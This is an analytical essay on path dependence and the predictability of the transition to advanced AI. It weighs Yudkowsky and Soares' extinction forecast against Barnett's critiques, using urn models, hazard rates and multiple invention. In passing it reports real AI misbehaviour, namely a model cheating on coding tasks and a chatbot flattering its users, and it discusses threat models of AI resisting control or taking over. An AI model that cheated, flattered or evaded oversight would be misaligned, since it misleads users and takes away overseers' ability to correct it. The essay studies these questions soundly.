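# Path dependence and unpredictability in the transition to advanced AI societies

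## What does it mean for an outcome to depend on the path taken?

The transition to advanced AI is the period between today's AI and a society in which AI does most of the work and the pace of change has settled. Writers disagree about how much of it anyone can foresee. Some hold that the outcome is predictable even though the decades before it are not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, compare this to knowing that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt without being able to work out where each molecule will go. Others think that the outcome is still open and that events along the way will help decide it. The philosopher William MacAskill defends a version of this view in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition. A third group doubts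 that anyone can foresee either the path or the outcome.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds both individuals and large organisations at nearly all cognitive work. Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which nearly every possible technology exists. In arguments about path dependence, "the end" may mean the end of the transition or technological maturity, and a forecast that is right about one can be wrong about the other.

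### Path dependence and related terms

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order and accidents of earlier events as well as on its starting conditions. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, gives the example of a jury whose members speak in turn. If each juror considers only how many people before them said "guilty", the order of those opinions doesn't matter. If jurors also give weight to who spoke first, the same opinions in a different order can lead to a different verdict. Page reserves "path dependence" for cases where order can matter, and calls cases where only the tally matters "phat dependence", an anagram. The economic historian Paul David, who brought the term into wide use among economists, defines it more broadly. For David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, a process is path dependent if its own history changes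 the long-run probabilities of where it ends up. Both juries fit this definition if their early speakers can change the verdict.

An event is contingent if it could easily have gone otherwise. Missing a train is contingent, and usually it only delays the traveller by half an hour. But if the traveller meets a future spouse on the next train, the effects last for decades. Path dependence requires contingent events with lasting effects. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argues that such events are common in politics, since small or contingent events can have large consequences and some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse.

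Convergence is the tendency of processes to reach the same outcome even when they start or unfold differently. For example, a hot coffee and an iced tea left on the same desk overnight are both at room temperature by morning.

An absorbing state is one that a process cannot leave. A gambler with no money and no credit is in one, because they cannot place another bet. Someone who never stops playing against a much richer casino will almost certainly end up there, although nobody can predict when. David calls a process with a single absorbing state "pre-destined", even when every step in it is random. If two friends instead toss coins for each other's money until one of them has all of it, the game has two absorbing states. The tosses determine which one it reaches, so the game is path dependent. Knowing that an absorbing state exists is therefore of little use to a forecaster, who also needs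 to know how many there are and whether the process can reach more than one.

Lock-in is an event after which the range of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of the world is much smaller than before. Friends who all join the same messaging app are mildly locked in, because each stays while the others are there, and they may all stay even if everyone would prefer that the whole group switch to a rival app. David describes lock-in as entry into a region that a system can leave only through some outside force or shock. He adds that people can lock in the best arrangement on offer as well as one they come to regret. Much of the literature uses the word less neutrally. *Unlocking “lock-in” and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023) compares how eight fields use the term, and several of the definitions it collects treat lock-in as bad, such as the sociologists' "behavioral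 lock-in", which means habits stuck in an inefficient arrangement. The neutral sense is better for thinking about AI, because a good constitution might prove as hard to dislodge as a tyranny.

### The Pólya urn

The standard model of path dependence is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya, though Andrei Markov studied it first, in 1906. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Drawing a red ball makes red more likely on the next draw. Economists took an interest because technologies competing for buyers can show the same rich-get-richer pattern, as in a well-known model by Brian Arthur.

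The chance of drawing red three times and then black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. The chance of drawing black first and then red three times is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, also 1/20. The black ball can turn up in any of four positions, so the chance of three reds in four draws is 4/20, or 1/5. The chances of zero, one, two and four reds are also 1/5 each. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist’s Urn*, shows that after any number of draws n, each possible number of reds from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). As the draws continue, the share of red converges with probability one to a fixed value. Before the first draw, that value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

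Suppose that 70 of the first 100 draws were red. The urn now holds 71 red balls and 31 black, and from here on it behaves like a new urn that started with those contents. According to Mailler, the long-run share of red in such an urn follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Here that is Beta(71, 31), which gives a share x a density proportional to x⁷⁰(1 − x)³⁰. Its mean is 71/102, or about 0.70, and 95% of the probability lies between about 0.61 and 0.78. The 95% range would be about 0.4 to 0.9 after ten draws with seven red, and 0.67 to 0.73 after 1,000 draws with 700 red.

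The early draws have made a previously unforeseeable outcome foreseeable, without any new information about how the urn works. The first draw moves the chance of red from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the 101st moves it by less than one percentage point. The urn is path dependent in David's sense, and most of the literature treats it as the textbook case. Page points out that it is not path dependent in his strict sense, because only the tally of past draws matters, not their order.

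In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are, to fall by about a third this century. The first draw from the urn has a similar effect, reducing the variance of the long-run share by exactly a third, from 1/12 to 1/18. That is a large reduction for a single draw, but two-thirds of the variance remains.

Mailler describes another procedure that produces identical behaviour. A hidden number between 0 and 1 is chosen at random, and each step adds a red ball with that probability and a black ball otherwise. The hidden number fixes the eventual proportion of red balls from the start, and the draws only reveal it. Yet any given sequence of colours is equally likely under both procedures, so an observer who sees only the colours cannot tell which one is running. People who argue from history have a similar problem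 because they can observe only one run, and a long-settled outcome looks the same whether early accidents produced it or hidden conditions had fixed it all along.

Interference does distinguish the urn from the hidden-number version. Adding one red ball to the urn before the first draw raises the expected long-run share of red from 1/2 to 2/3. In the hidden-number version, the same change leaves the long-run share where it was, because one ball is negligible among millions. Timing also matters in the urn. If the extra ball is added after the hundredth draw in the example above, the expected share rises by only 0.3 of a percentage point. Much of the practical dispute about AI is over which version the transition resembles. Small pushes matter now but will soon stop mattering if it resembles the urn, and they never mattered if it resembles the hidden-number version.

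The forecast of 0.61 to 0.78 also depends on nobody tampering with the urn. If someone added a thousand black balls after the hundredth draw, red would fall from 70% of the contents to about 6%. David's outside shock is an event of this kind.

### When history washes out

Past draws can change the odds of later ones, even through self-reinforcement, without changing the long-run outcome. Page built several variants of the urn to show this. In one, both colours reinforce themselves, but brown does so much more strongly than maroon and takes over the entire urn every time. In another, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so past draws still affect the next one, but the share always drifts back to one half. In Mailler's example, every draw adds some balls of both colours, and the urn settles at about 63% of one colour and 37% of the other, whether it began with one ball of each or with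 a million red balls and one black.

Page therefore separates the claim that what happens this year depends on what happened before, which is true of nearly everything, from the claim that the long-run pattern depends on it, which is much harder to establish. A mathematical result called the Ergodic Theorem rules out the second kind of dependence for any process that has a finite number of possible states, has unchanging rules for moving between them, and can get from any state to any other by some route, however unlikely. Such a process has exactly one long-run distribution of outcomes, whatever its history.

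Anyone who says that the early history of AI will matter permanently has to say which of those conditions fails. Extinction would violate the requirement of a route back. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several other developments that might produce very persistent effects, including AGI-enforced institutions. The condition of unchanging rules looks the weakest, since a new technology can alter how societies change as well as what they are like. History could also matter for a long time without mattering permanently. Page notes that there can be so many states, and the approach to the long-run pattern can be so slow, that the pattern is useless as a prediction. If a society's origins would stop affecting it only after a million years, its history still matters for most purposes.

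### Four kinds of forecast

We can predict both the path a planet takes and where it will end up. An astronomer who knows where Mars is tonight can calculate where it will be at the end of the century and at every moment in between.

We can predict only the end state of a melting ice cube. The path is too complicated to predict, but almost every path leads to the same glass of water. Yudkowsky and Soares pair this example with a lottery ticket. Nobody knows which numbers the buyer will choose or which will be drawn, and that uncertainty is why we can confidently predict that the ticket will lose.

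The reverse is true of weather, where forecasters do well on tomorrow's rain but cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until they make the forecast useless. David objects to critics of path dependence, among them the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who have treated it as much the same thing as chaos. A chaotic system in the mathematical sense follows fixed rules with no element of chance, so measuring the starting point better allows a longer forecast. In the urn, knowing the starting point perfectly does not help, because the draws that decide the outcome have yet to happen.

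At the start, the next draw from the urn is a coin toss and the long-run share could be anything. By the thousandth draw, the next ball is still uncertain, at roughly 70 to 30, but the long-run share is known to within a few points. The urn is now like the ice cube, with an unpredictable path and a predictable end. So two people who disagree about whether the outcome of the AI transition is foreseeable may be disagreeing about how many of the draws that matter have already taken place.

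### How finely the outcome is described

They may also be describing the outcome at different levels of detail. Even for the urn, we can be certain before the first draw that the share of red will settle somewhere. But red has only an even chance of ending up with the majority, and its share has a one-in-five chance of settling between 0.6 and 0.8. After 100 draws with 70 red, a red majority is all but certain, and a final share between 0.6 and 0.8 has a probability above 95%. Conversely, we can safely forecast that the ice cube will melt, but we have no hope of forecasting whether a particular molecule will be near the rim of the glass at that moment.

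Page gives the settlement of the American West as an example. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, and which part of the continent developed first depended partly on whether farmers, trappers or gold seekers led the way. The expansion itself may not have depended on any of this. Page suggests that people would eventually have gone from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. Nobody can test this supposition, but it illustrates how the details of a historical process can depend on the path taken even if the broad outcome does not.

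Forecasts about AI also vary in how much detail they specify. "Society will be rich" is a coarse description that many paths could make true, since it holds whether everyone shares the wealth or one family owns nearly all of it. Most of the paths that lead to riches would make a finer description, such as "this group will rule", false. Someone can therefore have good reason to be confident in the first forecast and have no idea about the second. The coarse forecast is safer because it rules out less, but it may leave open most of what people care about, such as who holds power, how they got it, and whether anyone can take it away from them.

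## Can the end be foreseen when the way there cannot?

"Everyone dies" is as coarse a forecast as "society will be rich", but it leaves open very little that people care about. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to their 2025 book, defend it by separating hard predictions from easy ones. They think it is hard to predict when someone will develop a technology, but fairly easy to predict that somebody will eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. They admit that they don't know what the headlines about AI will be in two years, or whether humanity has ten years left, but they claim it is easy to predict that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence any time soon.

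The forecast applies only if someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, and it doesn't cover whether anyone will. Sympathetic readers state it more weakly. *Book Review* agrees with most of the argument but would put "probably" before "dies". *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the easy call as a loss of control by default, which is less specific, since people could lose control of an AI that then left them alive.

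Easy calls can also be wrong. The blogger lincolnquirk searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the phrase "easy call" and found it applied to Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose airliner broke up in mid-air in 1972. Anyone would have predicted her death, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares offer her case as a reason for hope.

The second part of the book is a story in which an AI kills everyone. An online supplement, *One Extinction Scenario*, says the story isn't meant as a prediction. A story with twenty turns, each 80% likely, has only about a 1% chance of happening as told. The ending can still be close to certain if nearly all the other possible stories end the same way. To weaken the forecast, a critic therefore has to show that a good share of those stories end differently, not just that one turn of the plot is unlikely.

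### What the chess example needs

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they point out that they could not predict its moves against them, because that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish, but could easily predict that it would win. They think the same holds for AI that acts in the real world, and that as it gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict while it becomes safer to predict that it will achieve its goals.

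An onlooker can sometimes predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves that lead to it. One explanation is that the rules of chess fix the consequences of every position, but no player can work all of them out. A surprising move by a much stronger player is therefore evidence of consequences that the onlooker missed. If Stockfish gives up a rook for no visible reason, a sensible opponent becomes more worried.

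Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* has a more everyday example. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, even without knowing where in the city they started. He does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the streets.

A commenter on a LessWrong repost of the essay objected that coin tosses behave the same way. Nobody can predict each toss, but about half of a thousand tosses will be heads, and the coin has no goal. The objection shows that an unpredictable path to a predictable end is no sign of intelligence. It also separates two kinds of evidence that the book uses side by side. The total for the coin is predictable because chance deviations mostly cancel out, and much the same is true of the molecules in the melting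 ice cube. The drive to the airport has a predictable end because the friend at the wheel will go around a closed road. That makes the forecast robust to obstacles but very sensitive to where the friend wants to go. If the friend has secretly decided to go to the beach, a better driver is more likely to end up there instead of at the airport.

Chess makes the winner predictable because several things are true at once, and each of them needs an argument in the case of AI.

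The comparison with chess only works if humans and a superintelligence are in a contest. In chess one player's win is the other's loss, but people with different aims often trade or leave each other alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence neither to trade with us nor to leave us alone, because it could achieve more by using the matter and energy that sustain us for something else.

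The argument requires two sides, and Matthew Barnett, one of its critics, has asked why we should put all humans on one and all AIs on the other. AIs with different aims might oppose one another, and some might side with people.

For the winner of a game to be predictable when the moves are not, one side has to be much more skilled, and skill has to be able to decide the result. Even the chess engine Stockfish can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but hard to predict how.

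Finally, predicting the outcome requires that the stronger side have a fixed goal and that the forecaster know it. Stockfish meets this condition because its programmers built it to win at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, believe that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict". On their view, we could expect such an AI to achieve its goals without knowing what those goals will be.

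To conclude that humanity will go extinct, they also need to claim that almost every possible outcome is one without people. The lottery ticket analogy applies to this claim. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of forecast an antiprediction. "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor" sounds specific, but it rules out only a small region of all possible minds. Likewise, "the AI won't want what we want" rules out only a small set of possible goals.

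The lottery forecast is strong because we know how the numbers are drawn. A draw of six balls from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, all equally likely. AI training makes some results more likely than others, since developers select for behaviour they like. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) illustrates the point with a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. Of the many conceivable motives for sharing cookies, perhaps most are not generous, but nobody concludes that the cookies are probably poisoned.

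Besides counting possible goals, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, and expect it to produce similarly unintended preferences. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced creatures who love ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and his co-authors reply that natural selection can act on a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing the animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, and that children raised to believe lending at interest is wrong mostly grow up believing it.

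Neither comparison settles what training will do to a system much more capable than its trainers, but the forecast of extinction depends far more on that question than on the chess analogy. Someone who thinks training usually gets close to its target can accept the whole argument about Stockfish and still expect a good outcome, because a capable AI would then be very good at bringing about something we want.

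### The exchange of 2024

On 29 May 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares now leads, published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a plan for persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Barnett replied on LessWrong that he put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20%, and that he believed several people at MIRI put it above 80% this century unless there is a global pause. He complained that they rarely predicted anything that would happen before that outcome. Yudkowsky's answer to this complaint was that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points, which seemed to Barnett "like a cop-out". Forecasters usually do better on the near future than on the distant future, and he saw no good reason for AI to be an exception.

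Several people offered counterexamples. One was that scientists can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100 but can't predict the weather two months ahead. Barnett answered that this compares an average with a single day, and that the fair comparison is with the climate in 2040, which is easier to predict than the climate in 2100. He is right. The climate in 2100 also depends on how much carbon people emit before then, so climate scientists publish different projections for different emissions paths. The example supports the claim that broad outcomes are easier to predict than details, but not that the distant future is easier to predict than the near future.

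The same commenter who raised chemistry, discussed below, also suggested a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. The chance that it survives 60 half-lives is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. This example refutes any general rule that later states are harder to predict than earlier ones. But physicists can make this prediction because they have measured the decay of enormous numbers of identical atoms and know what the atom turns into, whereas nobody has observed even one transition to advanced AI.

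Another commenter compared superintelligence to flight. Centuries before anyone built a working aeroplane, Leonardo da Vinci could guess that people would fly, because birds showed that flight was possible. Human brains similarly show that intelligence is possible, and it would be surprising if they were the best that physics allows. This is a good argument that someone can eventually build superintelligence. It doesn't help predict what happens next, just as Leonardo could not have learned from birds whether aeroplanes would mostly carry holidaymakers or bombs. Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but pointed out that putting the chance of doom above 80% is a much stronger claim.

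The most instructive example was chemistry, where the stable products of a reaction are often easy to predict even when the intermediate stages are so brief that chemists struggle to observe them. Barnett agreed, but noted that chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect an equilibrium. He had not seen a compelling argument that AGI leads to an equilibrium that is easy to predict and depends little on how people develop AGI. He added that even if such an equilibrium exists, it would take more evidence to show that all humans are dead in it. The claim that AI has such an equilibrium needs an argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares tried to provide in their book the following year.

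Another objector in the same discussion accepted that the end may be easier to predict than most of the middle, but argued that a sound theory of the end should still yield some predictions about the middle. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear in the sky beforehand, even without knowing its colour. People who correctly expected Covid-19 to infect millions within five months also had expectations for the second month.

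Predicting the end without knowing the way is harder than the asteroid example suggests, because astronomers predict an impact by calculating the asteroid's path. The airport passenger can predict the arrival without knowing the route, but can also predict that the driver won't stop for a two-hour lunch. Similarly, one of the easy calls that lincolnquirk found in the book is that someone in 1975 could have predicted that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. A theory about steering therefore limits what happens on the way, but less than a theory of orbits does.

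Barnett and his co-authors made the point again in November 2025, calling a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from existing systems, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They see such behavior as what one would expect if AIs have alien drives, while their critics answer that cheating and flattery are thoroughly human.

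In the 2024 discussion, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If both predict the same observations up to some date, neither is more testable than the other until then. Cheating and flattery fit alien drives and human drives about equally well, so they do little to favour the book's theory over the critics' or the reverse. A better test would be a behaviour that only one side expects, with the prediction written down before anyone looks for it.

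Another participant pointed out that, by the rules of probability, observations can raise someone's confidence in a theory only if other observations would have lowered it. Someone replied that people can also become more confident by thinking, as mathematicians do. Both are right, but anyone who counts an AI's bad behaviour as evidence for the theory has to count good behaviour as at least weak evidence against it.

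### One exit or two

Suppose a process has one absorbing state and a constant hazard rate of 5%, meaning that each year it has a 5% chance of entering that state if it hasn't already. The chance that it is still outside after n years is 0.95ⁿ. Now suppose there are two absorbing states, A and B, with hazards of 4% and 1% a year. The total hazard is still 5%, so the chance of having entered one or the other after n years is the same.

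| Years from now | Entered an absorbing state | Of which A | Of which B | Still outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 32.1% | 8.0% | 59.9% |
| 14 | 51.2% | 41.0% | 10.2% | 48.8% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 73.8% | 18.5% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 79.5% | 19.9% | 0.6% |

With one absorbing state, it is easy to predict whether the system will have entered it a year from now or a century from now. The prediction is hardest for 13 or 14 years from now, when the chance that it has entered is about even. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the end can be easier to predict than the middle. The date of entry remains very uncertain, with a 5% chance that it comes in the first year and a 5% chance that it takes more than 58 years.

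With two absorbing states, a forecaster can be just as sure that the process will end, but the odds of it ending in A rather than B are 80 to 20 at the start, and still 80 to 20 after 50 years if it hasn't ended by then. Similarly, potassium-40 decays into calcium about 89% of the time and into argon about 11% of the time, and waiting doesn't make it easier to predict which one a particular atom will become. Different routes can also lead to the same end. Bismuth-212 can decay by either of two routes, and both lead to the same stable form of lead.

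In the two-state case, halving both hazards doubles the average wait from 20 years to 40 but leaves the odds at 80 to 20. Halving only the hazard of A changes the odds to about 67 to 33. Slowing everything down therefore improves the odds only if people use the extra time to lower the hazard of the worse ending relative to that of the better one.

Even when there is only one absorbing state, reaching it is inevitable only if the yearly chance of entering it doesn't fall too fast. If that chance starts at 5% and halves every ten years, the chance of ever entering the state is only about 53%.

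Yudkowsky and Soares believe that once someone builds superintelligence with current methods, there is effectively only one possible outcome. But they also campaign for a halt, which they would have no reason to do if they thought that outcome was inevitable. MIRI's strategy document adds that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. So on their view at least two endings are possible, and which one happens depends on what people do before anyone builds superintelligence.

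Barnett thinks the outcome remains open for longer. He and his co-authors expect AIs to pass through a long intermediate stage, in which they can resist human control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, much like a large company today. During that stage people could notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a gap between AI that is too weak to kill us and AI that would succeed if it tried, with no chance to correct a mistake once AI has crossed it. In the example's terms, they disagree about whether people can still change the hazards once AI becomes powerful.

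No society has yet gone through the transition to advanced AI, so no one can tell from data how many endings are possible. The case for a single ending rests on the claim that nearly all the goals training might produce are fatal to us. That claim is too contested to support the confidence we have that an ice cube will melt. A bet between two or more endings is a better model, even for someone who thinks the bad ending is much more likely.

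### A known limit and unknown routes

Researchers at Google DeepMind also describe a different kind of endpoint, which they understand better than the routes towards it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might progress from human-level AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It places both on a scale of intelligence whose upper end is an idealised agent called AIXI.

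The scale is the Legg-Hutter score, which measures how well an agent does across every task that a computer could in principle simulate. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such tasks μ, V is the total reward that the agent can expect on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple tasks count for more. A task that takes ten extra bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives the simpler ones more credence, updates on what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. By definition no agent scores higher.

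No computer can run AIXI because the calculation is impossible to complete, so programs can only approximate it. AIXI has been compared to thermodynamics, which set out the principles of heat engines without giving a design for a modern car engine.

Four routes from AGI to ASI have been proposed, and they could operate at the same time. Developers might keep scaling up computing power, models and data, but it is unclear how much each increase will improve capability. They might find a new kind of algorithm, which is hard to foresee almost by definition. Superintelligence might emerge from large groups of cooperating AIs, whose collective behaviour is poorly understood. Or AIs might speed up AI research, which could lead to explosive growth or fade quickly. There is no precedent for estimating the odds of either outcome.

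Small errors in forecasting the path soon become large ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Over ten years, that would be a factor of ten billion. A fivefold yearly rate would give a factor of about ten million, and a twentyfold rate about ten trillion. Uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction about the yearly rate therefore becomes a millionfold range after a decade.

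None of this is evidence for or against the forecast of extinction. AIXI is a ceiling on ability, and progress could stop far below it. The theory also takes the reward as given, so it has no bearing on what a real AI would pursue. Genewein and colleagues list physical limits that even a superintelligence could not escape, such as the speed of light and the time that experiments take, but they note that these limits don't settle whether it could cure ageing. They leave the question of where thriving humans would fit among such systems outside the scope of their work.

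### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper doubted that anyone could predict the course of history. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no one can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. Anyone who could say today exactly what a scientist will discover next year would already have made the discovery. He applied this to machines as well as people, since neither can work out its own future results before getting them.

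If Popper is right, nobody can predict in detail the parts of the coming decades that depend on discoveries not yet made. Those parts include most of the route to superintelligence, along with any new kinds of algorithm it requires. They also include the content of any method that might make superintelligence safe.

But Popper thought his argument left room for some social predictions. It allows forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions. A doctor in 1900 could not have predicted penicillin, but could have predicted that infected wounds would kill many soldiers in the next war unless someone found a better treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast has the same form, because it assumes that people build superintelligence with something like their present understanding. Popper's argument therefore doesn't rule it out, though it may be false for other reasons.

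The argument also doesn't stop us from predicting that someone will make a discovery when we can't say what it will be. Any spectator could have predicted that Garry Kasparov would find enough new ideas at the chessboard to beat an amateur. That prediction would have relied on the long record of his games. Researchers trying to make superintelligence safe have no such record, because no one has yet had a superintelligence to test their methods on.

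An unconditional forecast of how the transition ends must include a judgment about whether people will find a solution in time. Popper's argument counts equally against certainty that they will and certainty that they won't. Forecasters can still give odds, but they have to do so without knowing what the solution would look like.

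## Does technology fix where societies end up?

Barnett doubts that anyone can foresee human extinction from AI, but he is confident that AI will eventually do all the work that people now do. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that this will happen whatever anyone decides in the meantime. Their essay ends with a job advert for their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy.

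They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. Physics limits which technologies can work, each one depends on earlier ones, and economic incentives push people to build whatever works best. They conclude that, whatever people choose now, much the same technologies will arrive "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way".

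Applied to work, the argument is mostly about scale. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. On this view, firms that use AI only to help workers will lose to firms that use it to replace workers, and countries that hold back will fall behind.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely decides the shape of society. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. For example, someone could correctly predict that AI will take over every job but be wrong about how people will live afterwards.

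### Inventions with several inventors

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical device. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. If Bell had never been born, we would still have telephones. Barnett and colleagues give other examples, such as the aluminium smelting method that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered in 1886. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* adds the light bulb and the integrated circuit.

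In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had a claim to inventing the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently thought of an electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They concluded that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions are in place, although nobody can know them in advance.

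A list like this can't show how common multiple discovery is, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts to count both kinds of discovery in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology found that more than one team had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases.

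The figure for American patents was only about 0.02%, based on 1,329 disputes over who invented something first among some 6.3 million patents. That probably misses many cases, since an inventor who learns that somebody else has already invented the same thing has little reason to apply. An article in INSEAD Knowledge points out that scientists can share credit for a discovery, but inventors generally can't.

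Clancy uses these rates to estimate how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if a researcher drops it. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. But important ideas attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after twenty years falls to 12%.

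Even if an invention has only a 2.5% chance of being made each year, the chance that it still hasn't been made falls to about 8% after a century, provided that the yearly chance stays constant. An invention can therefore be close to certain over several centuries but quite uncertain over the few decades that the transition to advanced AI might take.

Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust but its branches and twigs are not. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody recognises until afterwards. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, may be one of them. According to Potter, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily, its scientific and technical ingredients were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Barnett and colleagues instead cite GPT-4, which OpenAI trained only about two years after enough computing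 power became available.

AI that can do people's jobs is more like GPT-4 than the maser in this respect. It would obviously be worth a lot of money, and if one company gave up, others would continue. The research on multiple discovery therefore supports Mechanize's broad forecast, but it gives much less support to the claim that technologies will arrive in the same order and the same way. For instance, a method for keeping AI under control might easily arrive ten years earlier or later depending on who works on it.

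The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery was the dominant pattern in science, and Mechanize's founders quote him approvingly. But his paper *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* sets two conditions for a discovery to become "virtually inevitable". The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and enough investigators must be paying attention to the problem. Governments, companies and universities strongly influence the second, because they decide which research to fund.

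When scientists lose contact, they start to work on different things. During the First World War, the share of citations to enemy scientists fell by 85%, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year. The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might help, when he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Hall and Héroult made their discovery without knowing of each other's work, but they lived in similar economies and could build on the same chemistry. The coincidence shows that neither man was essential, but we can infer little from it about what a very different society would have invented.

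Societies that had no contact are a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, a currency, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. The ancestors of the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and they include the wheel among the inventions distant civilisations made independently.

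Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI company that builds models for individual users, replies in *Technocalvinism* that the people of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago is unconvinced, because people can push carts and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas without harnessing them to anything. A determinist might answer that a llama is more useful on a mountain path with a pack than with a cart. If so, local conditions can lead a society to leave a well-known invention unused for centuries.

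### How competition punishes refusal

A society may end up with a technology it does not want because other societies are using it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe described this mechanism in 2015 and called it military–economic adaptationism. If a technology makes its users richer or better armed, a society that refuses it falls behind. Its rivals may then conquer it, or it may adopt the technology for fear of being conquered. After enough rounds of this, most of the remaining societies have the technology, even if none of them would have chosen a world that contains it.

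Japan illustrates both the mechanism and its limits. From the 1630s its rulers severely restricted contact with foreigners. In an online discussion that the AI researcher Jan Kulveit started about the Mechanize essay, one commenter cited Japan in this period as a society that did fairly well without developing more advanced technology. It could do so for about 220 years because no stronger power tried very hard to get in. The policy collapsed soon after American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had railways and a modern navy.

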